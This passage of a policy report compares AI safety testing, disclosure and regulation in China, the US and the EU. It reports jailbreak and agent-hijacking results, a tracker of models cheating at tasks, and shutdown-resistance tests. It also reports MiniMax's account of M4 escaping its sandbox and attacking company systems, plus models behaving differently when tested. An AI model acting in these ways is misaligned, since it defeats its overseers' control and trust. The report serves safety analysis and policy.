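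State tests of other products have similar priorities. In the second quarter of 2026, CAICT published results for OpenClaw-type agents, according to ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)*. In July the authorities began building another benchmark for large models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) links this work to worries about data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that models present as fact. These are sensible things to test, but none of them would show whether a model can plan a cyberattack or resist correction.

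CAICT's independence is also open to doubt. It co-founded the alliance through which companies made their promises, collects their reports on how they keep them, and withholds the names of those that do badly. A company that fails in private has a reason to improve and come back the next year, which may be why companies register at all. But withholding the names also means that customers and foreign researchers can't use the findings.

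### How Chinese and Western models compare

Outsiders can test Chinese models more easily than most American ones because so many Chinese models have open weights. Researchers at Peking University, for instance, found that a harmless question about the distance between two paths in a tree (a structure in computer science) could make DeepSeek-R1 reason endlessly. Random characters could do the same, and anyone with a copy of the model could check both results.

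The best-known comparison comes from the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which in September 2025 tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When CAISI used a common jailbreak (wording designed to get round a model's refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also about 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted to divert them from their task.

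These gaps are large, and CAISI being an agency of a rival government isn't enough reason to dismiss them. However, CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, without the filters DeepSeek uses on its own servers, so the test is fair for the downloaded models but harsh on DeepSeek's own app. DeepSeek also isn't typical of Chinese AI companies.

Holistic AI, a company that sells AI testing and governance software, tested a wider group in November 2025. The figures below come from TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge*. "Safe responses" is the share of all answers that were safe, and "jailbreak resistance" is the share of attempted jailbreaks that failed.

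| Model | Developer | Safe responses | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | Anthropic | Over 99% | 100% |
| MiniMax M2 (Thinking) | MiniMax | Over 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | Over 99% | 97% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Exp | DeepSeek | 94% | 87% |
| Qwen VL 32B Instruct | Alibaba | 94% | 84% |
| Qwen QwQ 32B | Alibaba | 87% | 32% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | Moonshot | 81% | 42% |

MiniMax's model matched Anthropic's, while one of Alibaba's let through about two-thirds of the jailbreaks. The two Alibaba models' scores differed by 52 points. The Chinese models thus vary much more among themselves than the best Chinese model differs from the best American one, so a model's country of origin is a poor guide to how well it refuses. A score of 100% means only that one vendor's set of attacks failed, and a determined attacker would try others.

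DeepSeek's result in this test, 87%, is hard to reconcile with CAISI's. This test used a newer model and different jailbreaks, which could explain much of the difference. A single percentage means little unless the reader knows which attack produced it.

The most recent comparison covers agents. The American security company Gray Swan ran the tests and launched a public tracker of the results in early December 2026. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that open-weight models fared worst, which reflects poorly on Chinese developers because most of the leading open models are Chinese. But the two models that cheated most often at their tasks were American. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

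#### Tests by Chinese researchers

Some of the most relevant work on loss of control comes from China. Shanghai AI Laboratory ran the same tests on 18 Chinese and Western models and found none in its red zone. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI that the researchers worried about much the same dangers as Western laboratories and got similar results. Another Shanghai laboratory, with ties to Fudan University, tested five leading open-weight models. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the laboratory found the building blocks of losing human control were already present and could be measured.

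Since late 2025, Concordia AI has run a platform that monitors models from several countries in four areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. It includes tests of both dangerous capabilities and safeguards, because a highly capable model that reliably refuses dangerous requests may be less worrying than a weaker one that helps anyone. Its November evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro examined whether the model could escape human control, including by resisting shutdown.

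These studies show that China has people who can run the tests. But the researchers mostly worked on models that were already public, so the studies don't show whether developers run the tests before release.

#### Dangers that a test might miss

In a joint report of November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the chairman of another committee warned that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. A model could in theory pass every benchmark and still write weaker code for certain users, and a tester who didn't know which users to imitate would miss it.

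The warning is technically reasonable, but it applies to every developer. TC260 has described models, not only Chinese ones, that recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. The legislators also had a policy to promote, since their first recommendation was to build an American alternative to Chinese open models. Developers of any nationality could reduce the worry by offering better tests and access to training records.

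### The disclosures of autumn 2026

SemiAnalysis stopped counting on 15 September, just before Chinese companies began to publish more. Tencent released its Hy4 model with an 81-page system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The card included independent evaluations of frontier risks, which Thorbecke says no major Chinese AI company had published before. DeepSeek paid for the outside assessment of V4 Pro. Moonshot reduced the cyberattack abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship closed.

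When MiniMax launched M4 in December, it reported that during testing and training the model had broken modern encryption schemes with no published break. The company said M4 also found and fixed many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code. M4 combined flaws to escape its isolated test environment, gain higher privileges on an outside machine and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure, which the company then strengthened. MiniMax restricted some abilities in the public version and will offer them separately to a few approved research institutions in China, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

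MiniMax's safety disclosure is useful in one respect, because the company named a danger, admitted that the model had acted against the company's own systems, and changed the release. The disclosure also presents the product as extraordinarily capable, which could help sales. Only a test by someone outside the company would establish how MiniMax restricted the abilities and whether retraining brings them back.

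Five or six disclosures would barely change SemiAnalysis's average, even if all of them counted. But they cover flagship models, the releases for which a missing report matters most. If the companies do the same for their next flagships, the 3.6% figure will soon be mostly out of date.

### Private reports and published papers

Defenders of the Chinese companies reply that regulators see much that the public doesn't. This is certainly true for content, but less clear for severe risks. The law professor Zhang Linghan, head of a university institute for AI governance, said in an interview summarised by ChinAI that China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming and depend mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government. If that is right, the regulator may have no unpublished test results on biological weapons or loss of control, because nobody was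 required to produce them.

In December 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security reported on a year of police checks of registered AI services. More than 60% of the companies inspected had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data, and over 200 services lacked required cybersecurity protections. *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the bureau gave no total and named no company, so a user of Qwen or Kimi cannot tell whether either model was affected.

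Another defence, from some of the people Asia Society spoke to in Shanghai, is that American limits on chips leave Chinese laboratories with less computing power for testing. A thorough evaluation of an agent can take thousands of long runs, so a shortage could well reduce how much a company tests. It doesn't excuse withholding the results of tests already done, since publishing them requires no extra computing power.

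Chinese companies have also published safety results in scientific papers, so a search of launch announcements might miss them. The best example is DeepSeek's paper on R1, which appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, and DeepSeek added detail on safety and training data after the reviewers asked for it. The company compared R1's safety with that of several rivals, using public benchmarks and its own questions. It rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and found that safety improved considerably with DeepSeek's separate risk-control system switched on. It advised anyone running the model themselves to add similar controls.

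DeepSeek was candid in reporting this result, which agrees with CAISI's finding that the model is weakest when run without added controls. But R1 had been available for download since January 2025, so people had been running it without those controls for eight months before readers learned that it needed them.

In the paper's supplement, DeepSeek also acknowledged that some of the web pages it collected for training contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and said this was unintentional. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* still found gaps. For example, DeepSeek had not made clear which data it gathered itself and which came from existing public collections.

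Anyone with enough computing power can download R1 and repeat the public benchmarks on their own copy, which they can't do with a closed American model. R1 scored better in the tests that used DeepSeek's risk-control system, but nobody outside the company can repeat those tests, because the system runs on DeepSeek's servers and can change from one day to the next.

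## What holds companies to their promises

Any developer that runs its own service can weaken or drop a safeguard it has promised. China has no set penalty for breaking a voluntary safety commitment, but violating its personal data rules can cost a company billions of yuan. California has made it illegal for a large developer to break its own published safety framework, though the fines are small.

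### Ethics committees in China

Chinese regulators first made AI ethics review compulsory through rules for scientific research in general. The science ministry and nine other bodies issued trial measures in autumn 2023, and they took effect that December. The full text, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (CSET, 2025), requires an organisation working on AI to set up an ethics committee if its research involves "sensitive" areas of ethics, but does not define "sensitive".

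A committee needs at least seven members, including technical experts, specialists in fields such as ethics and law, and people from other organisations. Two-thirds of the members present must approve a project, and the committee can later suspend or end it. The committee's organisation registers it with the government and reports on its work every year. DeepSeek's new committee has the minimum of seven members, but press accounts mention only company staff, so it would not meet these rules unless it has outside members.

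In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other departments added measures specific to AI. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which includes an unofficial translation, reads them as requiring every company developing AI to have a committee. The text is a little looser, because the duty refers back to the 2023 rule on sensitive research, and a company without a suitable committee can send its projects to an outside "service centre".

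Developers have to submit their plans, data sources and test methods, along with an assessment of the ethical risks and an emergency plan. Reviewers normally decide within 30 days. One of the six subjects they consider is "controllability and trustworthiness", which covers three questions:

- whether the system can cope with open environments, extreme situations and interference
- whether users can control, guide and intervene in its basic operation
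- whether the developer has plans for continuous monitoring and for emergencies

This is the closest China's binding rules come to explaining what "controllable" means for AI in general. The control belongs to users and developers, and none of the three questions concerns political content. But reviewers have no pass mark, whereas the national standard for chatbots sets exact pass rates for forbidden content.

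### Which projects need outside experts

Some projects also need a review by outside experts after the company's committee has approved them. China Electronics News, in a question-and-answer article on the 2026 measures, lists three kinds:

- systems joining people and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness
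- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health

All three were already on the 2023 list. A model that is very good at planning cyberattacks or designing pathogens doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. If it were also a popular chatbot, it would need expert review because of its influence on opinion, but that review might not cover pathogens.

Under Article 26 of the 2026 measures, a project can skip the expert review if another procedure, such as the filing of generative AI services, already covers ethics. For many chatbots, the main outside check could therefore be the CAC's filing process, which focuses on content.

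Geopolitechs compares the system to the regulation of medicines. As with medicines, reviewers can stop an AI project before it starts or while it is under way. Unlike new drugs, though, most AI projects need approval only from a committee that the developer appoints. The ministry was still exploring how to carry out the reviews in May 2026, when it started a pilot in selected provinces, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

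Neither set of measures contains its own fines. The 2023 rules prohibit forging review documents, starting a project without approval and going beyond what the committee approved, but authorities must find the penalty in another law. Companies are primarily responsible for investigating violations by their own staff. A higher authority takes over if it suspects the company itself or its managers.

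The 2026 measures refer to four laws for penalties, including the Personal Information Protection Law and the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress. The privacy law allows fines of up to 5% of a company's annual turnover, but only for misusing personal data. Offenders under the science law can lose public research funding, which would matter more to a university than to Alibaba.

### The amended Cybersecurity Law and incident reports

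The Cybersecurity Law has mentioned AI since its amendments took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the new Article 20, translated in Haynes Boone's *Strictest Amendment to China's Cyber Security Law in Effect*, the state supports AI research, improves ethical norms and "strengthens risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision". The article sets no duties for developers. Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime* also notes that Article 20 does not detail how it will be implemented.

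The amendments raised the fines for failing to protect a network. Laney Zhang of the Law Library of Congress says the new maximum is RMB 10 million (about $1.4 million) for operators of critical infrastructure and RMB 2 million for other network operators. Inside Privacy gives RMB 10 million as the maximum for companies generally. Baidu or DeepSeek might therefore face either limit, but even RMB 10 million is small for a large technology company.

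Companies must also report serious incidents. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report a "relatively major" incident, such as a leak of one million people's personal information or a direct loss of more than RMB 5 million, within four hours. A full report is due within 72 hours, and an analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident. Companies and the individuals responsible can be penalized for late or false reports, while prompt reporting can reduce or remove penalties.

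The rules' coverage of AI is mostly incidental. According to DLA Piper's *New stricter and 4 hour data breach reporting requirements for certain incidents* (2025), a reportable event has to harm a network, an information system, or the data and applications in it. An agent's escape from a test could be reportable if it damaged another company's servers and the losses were large enough. If a model lied to its testers about its ability to design a pathogen, the lie would not be reportable under this definition because it would not harm any of these.

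TC260 has written a more specific guide to classifying, grading and handling incidents in generative AI services (Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*). It can help a provider organise its response, but as guidance it does not create a new offence.

### The standing of standards and voluntary commitments

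TC260 also has no power to make its AI Safety Governance Framework binding. It writes in the preface to version 3.0 that the framework aims to build consensus on good practice. A company would not break the law by ignoring the framework's warnings about models resisting shutdown. Companies still have a reason to read it, because regulators can later turn such advice into rules.

The 2025 standard on generative AI is a recommended national standard, as the GB/T in its number indicates, but a provider that fails its tests will have trouble filing a service, so the content requirements are hard to avoid. It is less clear whether officials enforce the other requirements as well. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence* expresses doubt that the stricter measures are enforceable when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so fast.

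The AIIA commitments are the least binding. CAICT can ask signatories what they have done, and its links to the state put some pressure on them to answer, but the text sets no penalty for refusing. Chinese law forbids false advertising, so authorities might be able to punish a company that claimed to have run a safety test it never ran. They would have more trouble punishing one that promised "appropriate" safeguards and provided poor ones.

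### Complying without testing for dangerous abilities

SemiAnalysis, the American firm that counted published safety results, also concluded that a Chinese developer can follow every current rule without evaluating its models for dangerous capabilities. The texts of the main rules support this conclusion.

| Text | What the developer has to do | Dangerous-capability evaluation? |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI filing and the 2025 standard | Test for 31 listed risks, mostly in a model's content | Not required |
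| Ethics measures of 2023 and 2026 | Assess ethical risks and submit plans to a committee | Not required, though a committee could ask for one |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | Nothing specific to AI | Not required |
| Incident reporting measures | Report serious harm to networks or data | Not required |
| Agent guidelines of May 2026 | Get better at detecting, stopping and recovering from improper behaviour | Not required by name, but hard to follow without some testing of agents |
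| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Follow the advice voluntarily | No legal duty |

Older rules do not fill the gap. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require companies to let users turn off personalised results and forbid unfair price differences between customers, according to a survey of Chinese AI law by the firm Han Kun (2026). The 2023 rules on synthetic media mainly concern whether content is genuine. Both also impose filing duties on services that can influence public opinion.

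SemiAnalysis is right about what the rules require. Even the ethics measures, which provide the most plausible objection, let a company comply without testing its model. Reviewers must decide whether a project's risks are reasonable for its benefits, but a committee could approve a powerful biology model after reading a written risk assessment. Some companies will do more, since a conscientious committee could hardly judge such a model's risks without testing it.

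The industry ministry's planned safety benchmark probably won't change this. According to Chen, it will measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and cover 31 risks in five categories. The 2025 standard also has 31 risks in five categories. Outside testing is also optional for now. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards allow developers to commission third-party assessments, and that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

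### The AI law that China has not passed

A general AI law could require such tests. The State Council put a draft law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it. The legal publisher Chambers describes the change as a move away from a single comprehensive law. Regulators continued to write separate rules for particular products, including a draft on AI companions in December 2025.

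The idea returned in 2026. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* reported that the cabinet planned to speed up comprehensive AI legislation. The five-year plan published in March called for clearer duties for developers, operators and users, and for life-cycle risk management that includes safety monitoring and emergency response (The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026)). On 31 July a spokesman for the state planning agency promised faster work on the AI Law, the technology site IT之家 reported.

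The agency repeated the promise in more detail on 3 November. Wang Ruomeng, one of its officials, said that China would speed up AI legislation and establish safety standards and ethical norms covering a system's whole life. The government would regularly assess how its rules were being implemented and promptly revise outdated provisions. Companies would get transition periods, guidance and regulatory sandboxes in particular industries, according to the Chinese outlet Phoenix.

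Wang also said developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative. If the legislature makes disclosure mandatory, with deadlines and penalties, outsiders will learn much more about Chinese models than they do now. But Wang gave no date for a law and did not say whether it would include dangerous-capability evaluations. Phoenix called the plan one of the most comprehensive in the world, but that judgment is premature because the rules don't exist yet.

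Caixin confirmed the next day that China still had no national law specifically on AI. On 6 November, the legislature's standing committee adopted several laws, amended 15 others and ratified the agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, but Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) mentions no AI law. The amended laws included the Emergency Response Law, which researchers have suggested as a basis for regulating frontier AI, but the report doesn't say whether the amendments affect AI.

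### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

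A large developer must also follow the framework it publishes. If it doesn't, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company covered by the law adopted DeepSeek's rules and then released a top-tier model without the promised red-line analysis, California could sue it for breaking its own policy. If DeepSeek did the same in China, it would be breaking only a voluntary promise.

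SB 53 also covers some incidents that haven't yet hurt anyone. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The normal deadline is 15 days, compared with four hours in China, but the Chinese rules would cover this deception only if it harmed a network.

A weakness of the California law is that companies write their own frameworks and can change them, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law may also discourage promises that outsiders can check, because a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one.

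In an early dispute over SB 53, the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards required by the company's own framework. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous, Fortune reported. The accusation was possible because OpenAI had published a fairly specific framework, but the wording still left room to dispute whether the company had followed it.

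New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for a company just above the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is only about 0.2% of annual revenue, so the threat of publicity and litigation probably matters more.

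Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026. The law takes effect in 2027, but the audits don't start until 2028. They could address the main weakness of the other two laws, under which a regulator has to find out from outside whether a company has followed its framework.

### The European Union and the White House accord

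The EU's AI Act has stricter duties and larger fines. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents. In November 2025 the European Commission published a template for these incident reports (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*).

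These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, a power that none of the three American state laws provides.

A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter assess four risks in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act but has to show in another way that it complies.

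The Act also applies to Chinese companies that offer such models in the EU, and publishing the weights does not exempt a model with systemic risk. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy concerns "systemic" risks and covers almost the same four dangers as the code. European law may therefore have influenced the first detailed release rules from a leading Chinese developer more than Chinese law did, although DeepSeek also drew on a Chinese framework with similar categories.

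The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

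| Rule | Who it covers | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Main duties: over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents, normally within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
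| EU AI Act | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Evaluate models, reduce risks, secure models, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| White House accord | Companies that signed | Safety teams, outside auditors, internal controls | None |

Companies made both the accord and the AIIA commitments with a government watching, and neither has a penalty. The accord has the advantage of near-term deadlines, so anyone can ask on 1 January whether the six companies have hired their auditors, though it may be harder to find out what the auditors were allowed to see.

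### Didi and Facebook

How regulators act can matter more than the wording of the rules. The best-known Chinese example is the ride-hailing company Didi. It listed in New York on 30 June 2021, although the CAC had suggested that it wait, according to the Wall Street Journal. On 2 July the CAC opened a cybersecurity review and stopped Didi from registering new users. Two days later it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app.

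The cybersecurity review rules then in force mainly covered purchases by operators of critical infrastructure. A rule requiring large platforms to seek a review before listing abroad took effect only in February 2022. That July, the CAC fined Didi RMB 8.026 billion (about $1.2 billion), more than 4% of its annual revenue, for personal data violations. Two of the laws the CAC cited had taken effect after it removed the app.

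Facebook is a useful American comparison because it was penalised for breaking a promise. In 2012 it settled a case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, by agreeing not to mislead users about their privacy. The FTC opened a new investigation in March 2018 and concluded that Facebook had broken the agreement. In July 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty and required new privacy controls, including a board committee. A federal judge approved the settlement in 2020.

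Neither case involved an AI safety promise, but the same methods would work for one. The CAC removed Didi's app four days after the listing, while the FTC took 16 months to reach its settlement with Facebook. If a model were causing serious harm, the Chinese approach would stop it faster. The American approach gave Facebook a known standard and a judge, and gave the public a detailed complaint to read.

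The FTC's general power over deceptive business practices also covers companies that have never signed an agreement with it. Even in a state without an AI law, a developer could face a case for claiming to have run a safety test it hadn't run, though it would be at much less risk of one if it honestly announced that it was dropping the test.

### Pressure without a formal penalty

Chinese regulators often start by summoning a company's managers for a talk (约谈). They can demand changes without proving a violation in court, and Didi's experience gives managers a strong reason to agree. The CAC could probably use the same method to stop the release of a model it thought dangerous, without waiting for an AI law.

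How regulators use this power depends on what they consider urgent. Their best-known interventions have concerned content, personal data, competition and finance, and no public case appears to involve a company's failure to test a model for dangerous capabilities. A company that doesn't know where the limit lies may become cautious about everything, but it will probably focus on the risks that have got other companies into trouble. The public may also never learn that a meeting took place.

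Western companies face more pressure from people outside government, such as journalists and private litigants. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to sign agreements not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Within days OpenAI said it would release former staff from these terms. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to the death, and the company introduced parental controls the next month. OpenAI made both changes before any court or regulator ordered it to.

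Such pressure depends on people inside a company being willing to talk. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the law. China's 2023 ethics measures let anyone report a violation to the authorities, and the 2026 measures require companies and local governments to provide channels for such reports, but neither text protects people who report from retaliation. If a DeepSeek engineer used one of these channels to report that the company had skipped a red-line analysis, officials might find that DeepSeek had broken its own policy but no Chinese rule.
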